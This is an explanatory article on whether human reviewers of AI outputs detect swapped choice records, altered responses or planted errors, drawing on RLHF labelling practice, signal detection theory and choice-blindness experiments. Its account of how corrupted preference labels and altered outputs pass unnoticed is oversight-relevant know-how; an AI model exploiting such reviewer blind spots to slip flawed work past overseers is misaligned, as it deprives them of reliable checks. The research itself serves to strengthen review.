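# Can human reviewers detect manipulated AI outputs, and can their own accounts of their judgments be trusted?

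## What reviewers are asked to notice and to report

In human review of AI outputs, people called reviewers judge what an AI system produces. Developers use these judgments to train systems, to compare them with each other and with human professionals, and to decide whether a piece of work is fit for release. Reviewers include engineers who approve AI-written code and annotators who are paid to label training data.

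Human review of AI outputs assumes that reviewers would notice if someone altered an output or the record of their choice, and that their later explanations describe what produced their judgments. Psychologists have given reason to doubt both assumptions, most famously in experiments on choice blindness, in which people accept and even defend an option they rejected a moment earlier. How far these doubts apply to AI review depends on exactly what a reviewer failed to notice and what she was reporting.

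### How developers use the judgments

Reviewers are most often asked to compare responses. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, which the developer stores as a preference label. Some interfaces use a scale that runs from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, but developers often discard the strength of the preference and train only on which response the annotator preferred. Reviewers may also rate one response at a time, with a score from 1 to 5 or the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply.

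To train a reward model, a developer gives it many labelled pairs of responses and adjusts it so that it tends to score the chosen response in each pair higher than the rejected one. The developer then uses the reward model's scores in place of human judgment to train another model or to pick the best of several answers from that model.

The usual penalty for a single pair is −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and the rejected response, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty depends only on the gap between the two scores, and it shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the other. If somebody swaps the labels on a pair, training therefore pushes the scores the wrong way. Lambert points out that a preference label identifies only the better of the responses shown, and that all of them may be wrong. Another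 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is mistaken.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this labelling people still do. Lambert says the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown, and finds no open model whose makers have published all their human preference data and how they collected it. Researchers who want to measure how often annotators make mistakes therefore mostly have to simulate the task.

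Testing relies on similar comparisons, made by more expensive people. For OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human experts, on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A comparison took over an hour on average, and the professionals agreed with one another 71% of the time. They also wrote justifications, which the researchers sorted to find out why models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mostly for failing to follow instructions, and GPT-5 mostly for bad formatting. The researchers thus used the stated reasons as data, which a developer might well act on.

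Human reviewers also check AI output before it is released or used. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In the leading open-source AI projects it analysed, code output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Ordinary businesses vary widely in how much they check. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 27% of respondents at organizations using generative AI said that employees review everything it creates before use, and a similar share said that employees check a fifth of it or less (reported in IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*).

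### Swapped choices, changed texts and flawed originals

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to cook pasta in La Paz, about 3,600 metres above sea level. One response explains that water boils there at about 88 °C, so the pasta needs longer than the time on the packet. Another recommends following the packet. The reviewer picks the first.

The next screen shows her the packet response under the heading "your choice", with a box for her reasons. This is a swap trial, in which both texts are unchanged and only the record of her choice is wrong. To notice the swap, she has to remember which response she picked, or at least recognise this one as the one she turned down.

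In a different case, her choice is left alone, but someone changes the response while she is at lunch so that it now gives the boiling point as 78 °C. She can catch this without knowing any physics if she remembers the earlier number. But she might also catch it by knowing physics, so an experimenter who wants to test memory alone would do better to change a detail that is equally acceptable either way, such as "the packet" to "the box".

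The response may instead have given 78 °C from the start, so the reviewer has no earlier version to remember. To catch the error, she has to know roughly how the boiling point falls with altitude, or find the number odd and look it up. A response can also mislead without stating anything false, for instance by correctly giving 88 °C but leaving out the longer cooking time the user needed. When researchers deliberately put such a flaw into an output, it is called a planted error.

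A reviewer may see an identical screen, down to the same wrong number, whether the text was changed or the original was flawed. But the resources she can draw on differ in the two cases, and so do the remedies. A developer can settle any dispute about a swapped choice by checking a stored log of her clicks, and can use software to compare two versions of a file and find every changed character automatically. Neither method helps if the answer was wrong when it arrived, in which case the developer needs reviewers with more knowledge, more time or better sources.

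Evidence about one failure therefore transfers poorly to another. An expert may forget her own choices but be excellent at checking facts, or remember them all and still accept a false claim outside her field. The failures must overlap somewhat, since a reviewer who barely reads the responses will be bad at detecting any problem in them. But a high rate of missed swaps doesn't measure how many false statements the same reviewers would miss.

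Reviewers may miss a swap because they chose almost at random and had little to remember, rather than because they forgot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no settled preference between responses and form one on the spot, or answer only because the task requires it. Their evidence comes from inconsistent ratings in two collections of human feedback. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that the problem is smaller where one response is clearly better. That would include the La Paz pair for anyone who has cooked at altitude. The problem should be worst for close calls and questions of value.

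### What a reviewer can report about a judgment

In post-hoc elicitation, researchers question a reviewer after she has made a judgment. She may tell them what she noticed ("this is not the response I picked"), why she judged as she did ("I picked it because it gave the boiling point"), or how sure she is ("I am 90% certain it is the better one"). Any of these statements can be false while the others are true, and each requires different evidence to disprove.

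A reviewer's report of a swap is easy to check against the log, and if the log contains no swap, the report is a false alarm. Silence is much harder to interpret. She may have seen the swap and kept quiet out of politeness, or because she blamed the website, and then only indirect evidence could reveal that she noticed, such as a long pause or a justification that fits the text she actually chose. A reviewer who reports the swap before any question hints at it (concurrent detection) gives better evidence than one who says she felt something was off only after the experimenter has revealed the trick. The revelation may have prompted the late report, even if the reviewer is being honest.

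A reviewer's stated reason is the hardest report to test, because it is a claim about what caused her choice. If she says she chose a response because it gives the boiling point, anyone can verify that it does, but she might have picked whichever response was longer. To find out, a researcher has to vary one feature at a time over many pairs of responses and see which changes affect the choices. If choices follow length and hardly respond to the presence of facts, while reviewers keep citing facts, then their reasons are wrong as explanations. A reviewer who sincerely gives such a reason is confabulating rather than lying.

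The GDPval rankings show how this could happen. Patwardhan and colleagues hid the names of the models but didn't change the style of the outputs. They concede that experts may have guessed the source, because OpenAI's outputs often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. If an expert's liking for one company tilted a ranking and the expert wrote only about layout, the justification would describe the document accurately but misstate the reason for the ranking. Removing these clues from half the copies would test whether they affected rankings across the whole group, but not which individual rankings they changed. Swap trials have an advantage here because the reviewer never picked the packet response, so her praise for it cannot be the reason for her choice.

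Checking whether a reviewer's stated confidence is accurate takes many judgments. One mistake at "90% certain" doesn't show that she is overconfident, since a well-calibrated person makes one such mistake in ten. If only 60% of the judgments she marks at 90% turn out right, her stated confidence is generally too high. When a judgment depends on taste and has no single right answer, the closest substitute is a prediction that can be checked, such as that a colleague would make the same choice. Experts who routinely put that at 95% would be overconfident on tasks like those in GDPval, where experts agreed 71% of the time.

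*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recorded whether overseers rejected a flawed item and whether they named the criterion it actually violated. It calls the second result a right-reason hit. The overseers were language models checking recommendations, but the idea applies equally to people. A reviewer who rejects the 78 °C response for being too long reaches the correct verdict without detecting the flaw.

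Some proposals for governing AI would rely heavily on questioning people after the fact. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research, in a meeting like a thesis defence, and to halt releases that depend on the work if nobody can explain it. The contributors would have to show what they understood when they approved the work and disclose anything they learned since. Auditors can test present knowledge fairly easily, but it is harder to establish when a person acquired it, because someone who has just read up on a topic may honestly believe that she knew it all along. The proposal sensibly has auditors look for documents from the time as well. Researchers have also tried to improve the questioning, for instance with the elicitation interview, in which a person relives a specific moment and describes how it unfolded without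 having to say why.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A reviewer who objected to every output would have a detection rate of 100%, even if she could not tell altered outputs from unaltered ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, therefore uses two measures, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines the hit rate as the share of signal trials on which a person reports the signal, and the false-alarm rate as the share of noise trials on which she reports one anyway. Here, altered outputs are the signal trials and unaltered outputs are the noise trials.

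Sensitivity combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formula is based on a model in which every output causes the reviewer some unease, altered outputs cause more on average, and she reports an output when her unease passes a threshold. The distance between the two averages is d′, and it stays the same wherever she sets the threshold. A d′ of zero means that altered and unaltered outputs feel alike to her.

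A reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. A more reluctant colleague with a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 0.3% has a d′ of −0.25 − (−2.75), also about 2.5. He misses three times as many alterations, but he is just as good at telling altered outputs from unaltered ones. He misses more because he wants more evidence before he reports an alteration.

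Then give each of them 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are altered.

| | Ready reporter | Reluctant reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.3% |
| d′ | about 2.5 | about 2.5 |
| Alterations caught, out of 10 | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms, out of 990 | about 50 | about 3 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 14% | about 57% |

The ready reporter catches 8 alterations but also raises some 50 false alarms, so about six of every seven flags are mistaken. This happens even with quite a good reviewer, because unaltered outputs are so much more numerous. Which of the two reporters a developer should prefer depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a wasted investigation, which d′ does not measure.

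The table probably overstates how many alterations both reviewers would catch, because it assumes that their rates stay the same when alterations are rare. Studies of visual search suggest that they don't. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. When targets are that rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become more reluctant to report them, and hits and false alarms both fall. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting prevalence from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. If the ready reporter's miss rate rose as much, she would miss 80% of alterations instead of 20%, and catch 2 of the 10. The effect may not be the same size when people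 read text instead of searching X-rays. But an experiment in which half the outputs contain planted errors probably overstates the share that the same reviewers would catch in their normal work.

Reporting only how often reviewers accept correct matches can hide differences in how often they accept wrong ones. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked pairs of photographs that four commercial face-recognition algorithms had selected as possible matches. When both photographs showed the same person, reviewers confirmed the match about equally often whichever algorithm had selected it. But when the photographs showed different people, reviewers wrongly accepted many more pairs from one algorithm than from the others, at the setting that let more mismatches through.

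High detection rates warrant the same suspicion. *Beyond Accuracy* gives a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%, which means the overseer also rejected more than half of the correct recommendations. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1, lower than that of the reluctant reporter, whose hit rate was 40%. Studies also differ in what they count as a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice from an AI, so failing to notice bad advice counts as a false alarm.

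A small experiment with a few dozen unaltered items also can't measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.3%, and an observed rate of zero makes z infinite. The usual correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies to people telling AI teammates from human ones, is to add 0.5 to the number of reports and 1 to the number of trials. With 4 altered and 16 unaltered items, the correction alone gives someone who never reports anything a d′ of about 0.6.

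In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped participants' choices between AI responses. Participants reported 9% of the swaps, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for trials without a swap. If participants had also complained on 9% of those trials, their sensitivity (d′) would be zero. If they had complained on only 0.1%, it would be about 1.75, and much of their silence would come from a high threshold for reporting. People hardly expect a survey to misstate their own answers, so unprompted complaints on ordinary trials are probably rare, but the 9% alone doesn't show how well participants could detect the swaps.

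## Psychology experiments that secretly swap a person's choice

Wu's swaps of AI responses are a recent use of a method that psychologists at Lund University in Sweden developed with photographs and a card trick. Participants only had to choose between two pictures and, seconds later, explain their choice with the picture in front of them. When the psychologists secretly swapped the pictures, most participants still accepted the one they had just rejected.

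### The face experiment

For *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) recruited 120 people for what they described as a study of choice and facial attractiveness. An experimenter held up two greyscale photographs of women, and the participant pointed at the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table for the participant to pick up. Each participant did this for 15 pairs, and on six of them the experimenter also asked why they had chosen that face.

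On the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, the experimenter held two cards in each hand, with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind the visible one. *Choice Blindness*, Johansson's doctoral thesis (2006), describes the technique, which stage magicians call black art. The front card had a black back and stayed on the black tabletop, while the experimenter's sleeve covered the hidden card as it slid across. About two seconds after the faces had disappeared from view, the participant picked up the card showing the face she had rejected, and the experimenter asked her to explain her choice.

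Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others could look for as long as they liked. The swapped faces came from two sets of pairs, one with an average similarity of 5.7 out of 10 and the other 3.4. The researchers excluded two people who saw through a clumsily performed trick, which left 354 swap trials.

Participants showed some sign of noticing at the time on 46 of these trials (13%), counting even vague remarks that something had gone wrong. After the last pair, the experimenter asked increasingly pointed questions and finally revealed the trick. Participants who then said they had noticed something could look through the photographs they had chosen and pick out the suspicious ones. These retrospective detections brought the total to 26%.

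The 13% figure is more reliable than the 26%, which may include some lucky guesses. The researchers counted correct picks even from people who had also picked out untouched photographs. If they had ended the interview after asking whether anything had seemed odd, they would have recorded only one retrospective detection.

Johansson and colleagues think even these rates are too high, because a person who catches one swap starts watching for the next. When they dropped every trial after a participant's first detection, the overall rate fell significantly. They give figures for two earlier versions of the experiment, both run on a computer. In the first, 22 people choosing between women's faces had five swaps each and detected 32% of them, or 20% after the correction. In the other, 18 people choosing between men's faces detected 37%, or 29% after the correction.

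This correction can also lower the detection rate too much. Suppose that 20 people in 100 catch every swap and the other 80 catch none. If each person sees three swaps, the group catches 60 out of 300, or 20%. Dropping each person's trials after their first catch leaves 20 catches in 260 trials, or about 8%, although nobody became more suspicious. Using the detection rate on each person's first swap would avoid both problems.

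Participants with unlimited viewing time caught more swaps than those with a fixed time, but whether the fixed time was two or five seconds didn't matter. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time. Most people in the two-second group said afterwards that they had had enough time to choose, so being rushed doesn't obviously explain why they missed swaps.

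The researchers also described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces to participants who had voiced no suspicion. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed swaps in such an experiment. A reviewer's claim that she would notice a wrong record of her own choice is therefore weak evidence that she would.

### Comparing the reasons

When the experimenter asked participants why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected, most simply answered. Three raters, who didn't know which reports followed a swap, scored each report for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between swapped and real choices on any of the three. Reports on swapped choices were about as long as the others, contained no more laughter and were empty no more often. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those reports.

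A few reports show which face the participant was describing. Some participants praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so it cannot have been the reason for their original choice. Others were still describing the face they had chosen, for example by praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. But many participants mentioned something both women had, such as nice eyes, and their words alone don't show which face they had in mind.

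In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) repeated the card trick with 80 new participants to look for subtler differences. Participants had four seconds per pair and detected 27.5% of the swaps. In one condition the experimenter accepted whatever answer they gave, and answers averaged 20 words. In the other he encouraged longer answers by nodding and asking what else they had thought of, and answers averaged 97 words. After removing detected swaps and spoiled recordings, the researchers had 228 reports on real choices and 163 on swapped ones.

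They measured more than 30 features of the wording, including hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, pronouns and variety of vocabulary. Only two features differed significantly, and only in the long reports. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of those about swapped choices, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%.

With so many comparisons, a couple of differences should turn up by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers it here to less than 0.002. The two differences had p-values of 0.019 and 0.016, so neither was significant after the correction. Neither appeared in the reports from the 2005 experiment either. The researchers then used software that represents a text's meaning based on which words tend to occur near its words in a million words of Swedish,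 and it also failed to distinguish the two kinds of report. The same methods were sensitive enough to distinguish men's reports from women's easily, with more than 20 significant differences in wording.

### Does it follow that ordinary reasons are invented?

In the 2005 paper, Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility, as a "radical reading", that people invent their reasons for ordinary choices too. Johansson argues in his thesis that people must be inventing at least some of the reasons they give after a swap, so if those reasons look just like the ones they give for real choices, the same mental process may produce both.

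But similar wording is poor evidence of a similar origin. Johansson and colleagues note that software based on word counts correctly distinguishes deliberate lies from true statements only about 60–65% of the time, and that untrained people do no better than chance. Someone who sincerely believes an invented reason should be even harder to identify than a liar, who knows she is making something up.

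The comparison also leaves out the people most likely to have remembered why they chose. The researchers had to discard trials in which participants noticed the swap, because someone who objects to a photograph doesn't explain why she picked it. The remaining reports on swapped choices therefore come from trials on which the original choice may have left a weak impression, while the reports on real choices come from both strong and weak impressions. The best clue that a participant invented a reason is that she cites a feature only the rejected face had. This clue isn't available for real choices, because the participant is holding the face she chose.

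Even if one process does produce both kinds of report, it could still often give the right reason on ordinary trials. People might look at the face in their hand, ask themselves what they like about it and give the answer as their reason. This would go wrong after a swap, but on an ordinary trial they are looking at the face they preferred and have the same tastes as a few seconds earlier. To find out how often their reasons are right, researchers would need to know what actually drew them to the face, which the card trick was not designed to measure.

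In a commentary on the 2006 paper, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard doubted that the experiment shows much about people's ordinary reasons for acting. They argued that participants hardly cared which face they had picked, and that inventing a reason made better sense of a bizarre situation than concluding that they had pointed at one face and received another. Moore and Haggard accepted that people are often wrong about why they acted, but thought that people usually know what they are doing. They suggested moral decisions as a more convincing test, and wondered whether some participants had noticed the swap and kept quiet.

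In their reply, the Lund researchers made a more modest claim than the radical reading, saying only that people may sometimes confabulate when they explain some kinds of decisions. They wrote that they would have preferred to find clear differences between the two sets of reports, because these could have helped them tell true reasons from invented ones. Since they found no clear differences, a developer can't take detail or certainty in a reviewer's written justification as a sign that the reason is genuine.

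### From faces to jam, tea and politics

The Lund group's next experiment, which Johansson summarises in his thesis, took place in a supermarket. The researchers asked 180 shoppers to taste two jams and smell two teas, rate them and choose a favourite of each. They then asked the shoppers to sample their choices again and explain them. For each shopper, they had swapped either the jam or the tea. The jars had two compartments, and an experimenter turned them upside down while a colleague distracted the shopper with a question.

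Shoppers detected 33.3% of the jam swaps and 32.2% of the tea swaps, including cases where they only thought the taste or smell had changed. When the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between mango and liquorice-flavoured tea, they noticed at most a fifth of swaps at the time and fewer than half in all. Half the shoppers received the product as a gift, which gave them a small stake in the result. The gift made no difference to how often shoppers detected jam swaps, and those who received it detected fewer tea swaps.

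Before the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) sent trained magicians into central Buenos Aires to pose as political researchers (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). The magicians asked 56 people to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the outgoing president's supporters from her opponents. Meanwhile, the magician filled in a second questionnaire with some of the answers reversed, swapped it for the original and asked the participant to justify several answers.

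Participants noticed something wrong with 53 (40%) of the 131 altered answers they discussed, and 48 of the 56 people accepted at least one. Those who noticed thought they had made a mistake when filling in the form, and nobody suspected a trick. If annotators react the same way to a swapped preference label, they may correct it without telling the developer.

Rieznik and colleagues also ran a larger version online, which 3,106 people completed. After answering the same 12 questions, participants saw four of their answers again, one at a time. For the 2,472 people in the treatment group, the software had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and then said whether they would like to change it. Those in the treatment group kept 55% of the altered answers.

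The remaining 45% does not measure how many people noticed the altered answers at the time, because the researchers counted a wish to change the answer as detection. Some people may have changed their minds, and the question invited a correction. The figure may also miss people who noticed that their answers were wrong and left, since 33% of the treatment group dropped out, compared with 27% of a control group with unaltered answers.

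Participants were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they did not correct the alteration. Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people can register an alteration without being aware of it. But people may also feel less sure of any answer near the middle of the scale, and the software moved altered answers to 40 or 60 on a 100-point scale, regardless of what the participant had originally marked. In the supermarket study, shoppers were as confident about swapped choices as about real ones.

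Rieznik and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people justified altered answers to questions about morality and politics, so the effect extends to the decisions Moore and Haggard had asked for. *This is the person you selected* (2014) examines the effect in eyewitness identification.

The table gives detection rates for all swaps or alterations, without the correction for earlier detections.

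| Material | Participants | What counted as detection | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's faces on cards, 2005 | 120 | Any sign at the time, or in the interview | 26% |
| Women's faces on cards, 2006 | 80 | Overall rate | 27.5% |
| Abstract patterns on a screen | 20 | Any sign at the time, or afterwards | 19% |
| Women's faces on a screen | 22 | Overall rate | 32% |
| Men's faces on a screen | 18 | Overall rate | 37% |
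| Jam | 180, shared with tea | An objection, a later claim to have noticed, or a sense that the taste had changed | 33.3% |
| Tea | 180, shared with jam | The same, for smell | 32.2% |
| Political answers on paper | 56 | Noticing a problem when asked to justify the answer | 40% |
| Political answers online | 2,472 | Wanting to change the answer when offered the chance | 45% |

People may notice swaps more often when politics is at stake, but this can't be established from the table, because in both political experiments the researchers drew participants' attention to a written record of their answers. In the online experiment, they also offered to correct that record.

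### What raises or lowers detection

The difference between the two options affects detection less than one would expect. Participants in the 2005 experiment were no better at detecting swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones. However, the average similarity of the two sets of faces differed by only 2.3 points on a ten-point scale, so a wider range might have produced an effect. Shoppers caught more swaps between the least similar jams and teas than between the most similar.

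How strongly a person prefers one option may matter more. In the street experiment, Rieznik and colleagues estimated that detection rose from 14% for answers at the neutral midpoint to 40% for complete agreement or disagreement. Nothing else they examined, including age, education and political engagement, predicted detection. Shoppers who rated one jam much higher than the other were also more likely to catch the swap, but the same didn't hold for tea. Annotators would probably miss the most swaps in the close cases that worry Ghafouri and colleagues.

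But a stronger opinion also makes the alteration bigger. The online experiment moved an answer of 55 on the scale by 15 points, to 40, but moved an answer of 100 by 60 points. People with strong views may therefore have noticed the change because of its size, not because of how strongly they felt. An experimenter could separate the two effects by moving every answer the same distance.

The strongest predictors of detection online included confidence, strength of agreement, gender and voting intention. Women were harder to deceive than men, whereas the face experiment had found no difference. But the researchers measured confidence after altering the answer, and low confidence in an altered answer may mean that the person already suspects it. The link between confidence and detection therefore doesn't show that people who are sure of their choices are better at noticing swaps.

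Poor memory is the most natural explanation for a missed swap. The participant may never have taken in the faces properly, or may have forgotten them in the two seconds before she picked up the card. Among other explanations, Johansson and colleagues consider that the new face may overwrite the memory of the old one, or that people may remember both faces but never compare them. Eye-tracking in the version with men's faces showed that participants looked at the photographs both before and after choosing. Some people also described the original face while holding the other one, so they had not forgotten it completely.

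Memory matters less in a political survey, because a participant who has forgotten her answer can still check whether she agrees with the statement now and object if the form shows the opposite view. Yet people accepted most of the altered answers. Either their opinions were unstable enough to change to match the form, or they did not check the answers against what they believed.

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found the opposite mistake. Their participants rejected, with very high confidence, the outcome they had wanted when it came through an action that didn't match the one they had intended. They were evidently checking what they had done as well as what they had received. If so, poor memory alone cannot explain choice blindness. In the card trick, a participant may remember her movement perfectly and still accept the wrong face, because the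 photograph comes from the hand she pointed at.

### Later memories and preferences

Accepting a swap also affects what people remember and choose afterwards. In one of the early computer experiments that Johansson describes, participants chose the pattern or face they preferred from each of 15 pairs, and the experimenters swapped three of their choices. In a surprise memory test, participants saw every pair again, without a time limit, and tried to recall which option they had preferred. For the swapped pairs, they tended to pick the option the swap had given them.

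When the 80 participants in the 2006 face experiment went through the pairs a second time, they were much more likely to pick a face they had originally rejected if the experimenter had presented it as their choice. The tendency was stronger among people who had talked about the face at length, and among those who had rated both faces for attractiveness straight after explaining the choice. Vogel and colleagues report that later preferences also shifted in the other direction among participants who had wrongly rejected an outcome they wanted.

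These changes appeared within the same session. In 2006 Johansson still wanted to study whether they would last and whether they would spread to general tastes, such as a liking for brunettes.

Changing a person's answer to one question does not necessarily change a larger commitment, such as how they intend to vote. At the end of the Argentine street experiment, the magician added up the altered answers and told participants that they were closer to the candidate they opposed. None of those who had named a candidate switched. Some said that their feelings ruled out voting for the other side, and others said that the questions had missed what they really believed. Online, 5% of the treatment group changed their voting intention, against 3.9% of the control group, a difference well within chance. Rieznik and colleagues modelled their experiment on an earlier Swedish one that had found changes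 in voting intention. They describe Argentine politics in 2015 as highly polarised, which may have made voters harder to persuade.

The smaller kind of change is more worrying for preference labels because it could keep developers from catching corrupted labels by showing annotators the same pair again. If an annotator has seen the wrong response presented as her choice and written a justification for it, her second answer may agree with the corrupted label. The face experiments suggest that asking for a longer justification would make this agreement more likely.

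### An old choice or a new one?

Philosophers can read the participant's explanation in two ways. On the choice-error view, she mistakes the second face for the one she chose and misreports her original choice. On the choice-change view, she comes to prefer the second face when she looks at it, without noticing that this is a new choice, and truthfully says what she likes about it.

On either view, her answer doesn't explain why she pointed at the first face, but the views differ on the rest of what she says. If she has changed her mind, she is right about what she prefers now and wrong only about how she came to prefer it. Similarly, a reviewer who defends a swapped AI response may be giving her honest opinion of that response. A developer could learn from that opinion but should not record it as the reason for her original label.

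The later choices and the memory test could each fit either view. People went on to pick the swapped face again, which seems to favour the choice-change view, but someone who wrongly believed she had chosen that face before might pick it again to be consistent. The memory test seems to favour the choice-error view because people misremembered what they had originally preferred, but a person whose preference had really changed could easily make the same mistake.

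If participants were justifying a new choice after a swap, they might speak more often in the present tense about the face in their hand. Johansson and colleagues looked for such a difference, reasoning that the current situation would weigh more heavily after a swap, and found none. This is only slight evidence against the view that participants had changed their choice, because the experimenter had asked why they chose the face, and people tend to answer in the tense of the question.

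Johansson prefers a third account, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On Dennett's view, people attribute beliefs and desires to one another and to themselves to make sense of behaviour, and these are not separate items stored in the brain. Something in the participant's brain led her to point at a face, but it need not have left a reason she could later look up. She sees the card in her hand, concludes that she must have wanted it and works out why. She would then be misinterpreting herself rather than misreading a record of her intention.

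Johansson contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs and desires are real states in the head that cause people to act. He thinks the experiments fit Dennett's view better but concedes that they don't refute Fodor's. A follower of Fodor can reply that the participant had a definite intention but then forgot it, or never compared it with the result. The cases where people praised a smile while holding a photo of a solemn face support Fodor's view, since these people had clearly retained something about their original choice.

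Testing a participant's general tastes after a swap could help show whether her explanation was mistaken or her taste had changed. Suppose she chooses a photograph of a dark-haired woman, is handed one of a blonde, and explains that she loves blondes. The experimenter could then show her new pairs of faces. If she picks blondes more often than she did before the swap, her taste has changed and her statement may have been true when she made it. If she only picks the same blonde again, she may be standing by a choice she believes she made.

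## Tests of whether people notice a swap without saying so

A participant may notice that the photograph is wrong and explain it anyway, although the choice-error and choice-change views both assume that she missed the swap. Moore and Haggard raised this possibility in 2006. It is hard to rule out from what participants say, because experimenters can't invite them to report a swap while keeping it secret. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for other signs that participants had noticed. They measured pupil size, which increases with surprise, and at the end asked participants to pick out the swapped choices.

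### People who said nothing but could pick out the swaps

Grassi and colleagues had 41 people choose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer. Participants saw each pair for three seconds and picked the photograph they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. On 16 of the 30 trials, they then rated the chosen photograph's beauty and their confidence in the choice. After that, they looked at a single photograph for five seconds and explained aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of those 16 trials, the computer showed the photograph they had rejected.

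Participants reported 185 of the 328 swaps (56.4%) at the time, counting explanations that clearly described the original photograph. After the last trial, the researchers told participants about the swaps and gave them a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a different order. Participants then picked out 84.5% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked out about 3% of the others. They identified 115 of the 138 swapped pairs that they had earlier shown no sign of noticing.

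Participants can't have done this by guessing. They marked 7.5 pairs each on average, and marking that many at random would have caught only about two of the eight swaps. The 3% false-alarm rate slightly overstates their accuracy, because it includes 14 pairs they hadn't been asked to explain, which were easy to rule out. But even if every wrong mark fell on the eight unswapped pairs they had explained, the rate would be only about 9%.

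The ten participants who had reported no swaps picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight, about as many as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped photograph. One participant exclaimed "Huh? I did not choose that" on seeing a wrong photograph, but then explained the choice.

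Of the people who had reported some swaps but not others, 13 answered a question about why they had stayed silent. Eleven said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven said they suspected a fault in the experiment (they could give more than one answer).

Participants gave these reasons after learning about the swaps, when some may have wanted to seem less gullible, so their earlier remarks are better evidence. Before revealing the swaps, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed something special about the experiment, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed photographs, including some who had kept quiet throughout. At the second swap, one person said, "It has happened twice now that I selected a different picture". She had evidently noticed the first swap too but said nothing. Only 10 of the 41 participants reported their first swap, although 31 identified it afterwards,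 and they spoke up more often as the swaps accumulated. Many seem to have waited until they had enough cases to blame the computer instead of themselves.

Participants were also more likely to report a swap if they had been confident in their choice. Unlike in the Argentine online experiment, the researchers asked about confidence before showing the swapped photograph, so low confidence can't have been a reaction to it. Confidence was much less strongly linked to picking out the swapped pair afterwards. People who were unsure of a choice may therefore have noticed the swap but felt less entitled to say so. The researchers told half the participants that correct choices would improve their chances of winning a €50 voucher, and this made no clear difference to reporting. But both groups described themselves as highly motivated, so the prize could have increased motivation only slightly.

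### The same test with faces

Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with greyscale photographs of women's faces, like those in the original card trick.

| | Colour photographs | Women's faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Picked out afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly picked out | 3.3% | 8.7% |
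| Reported swaps picked out afterwards | 86.5% | 52.7% |
| Unreported swaps picked out afterwards | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Neither reported nor picked out | 7.0% | 26.1% |

Participants reported about as many swaps at the time as those in the photograph experiment did, but were far worse at picking them out later. They failed to pick out almost half of the swaps they had complained about aloud, so with faces, the sheet largely tested memory.

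Participants reported fewer swaps when the two faces had similar attractiveness ratings. The pictures' beauty ratings had made no such difference in the photograph experiment.

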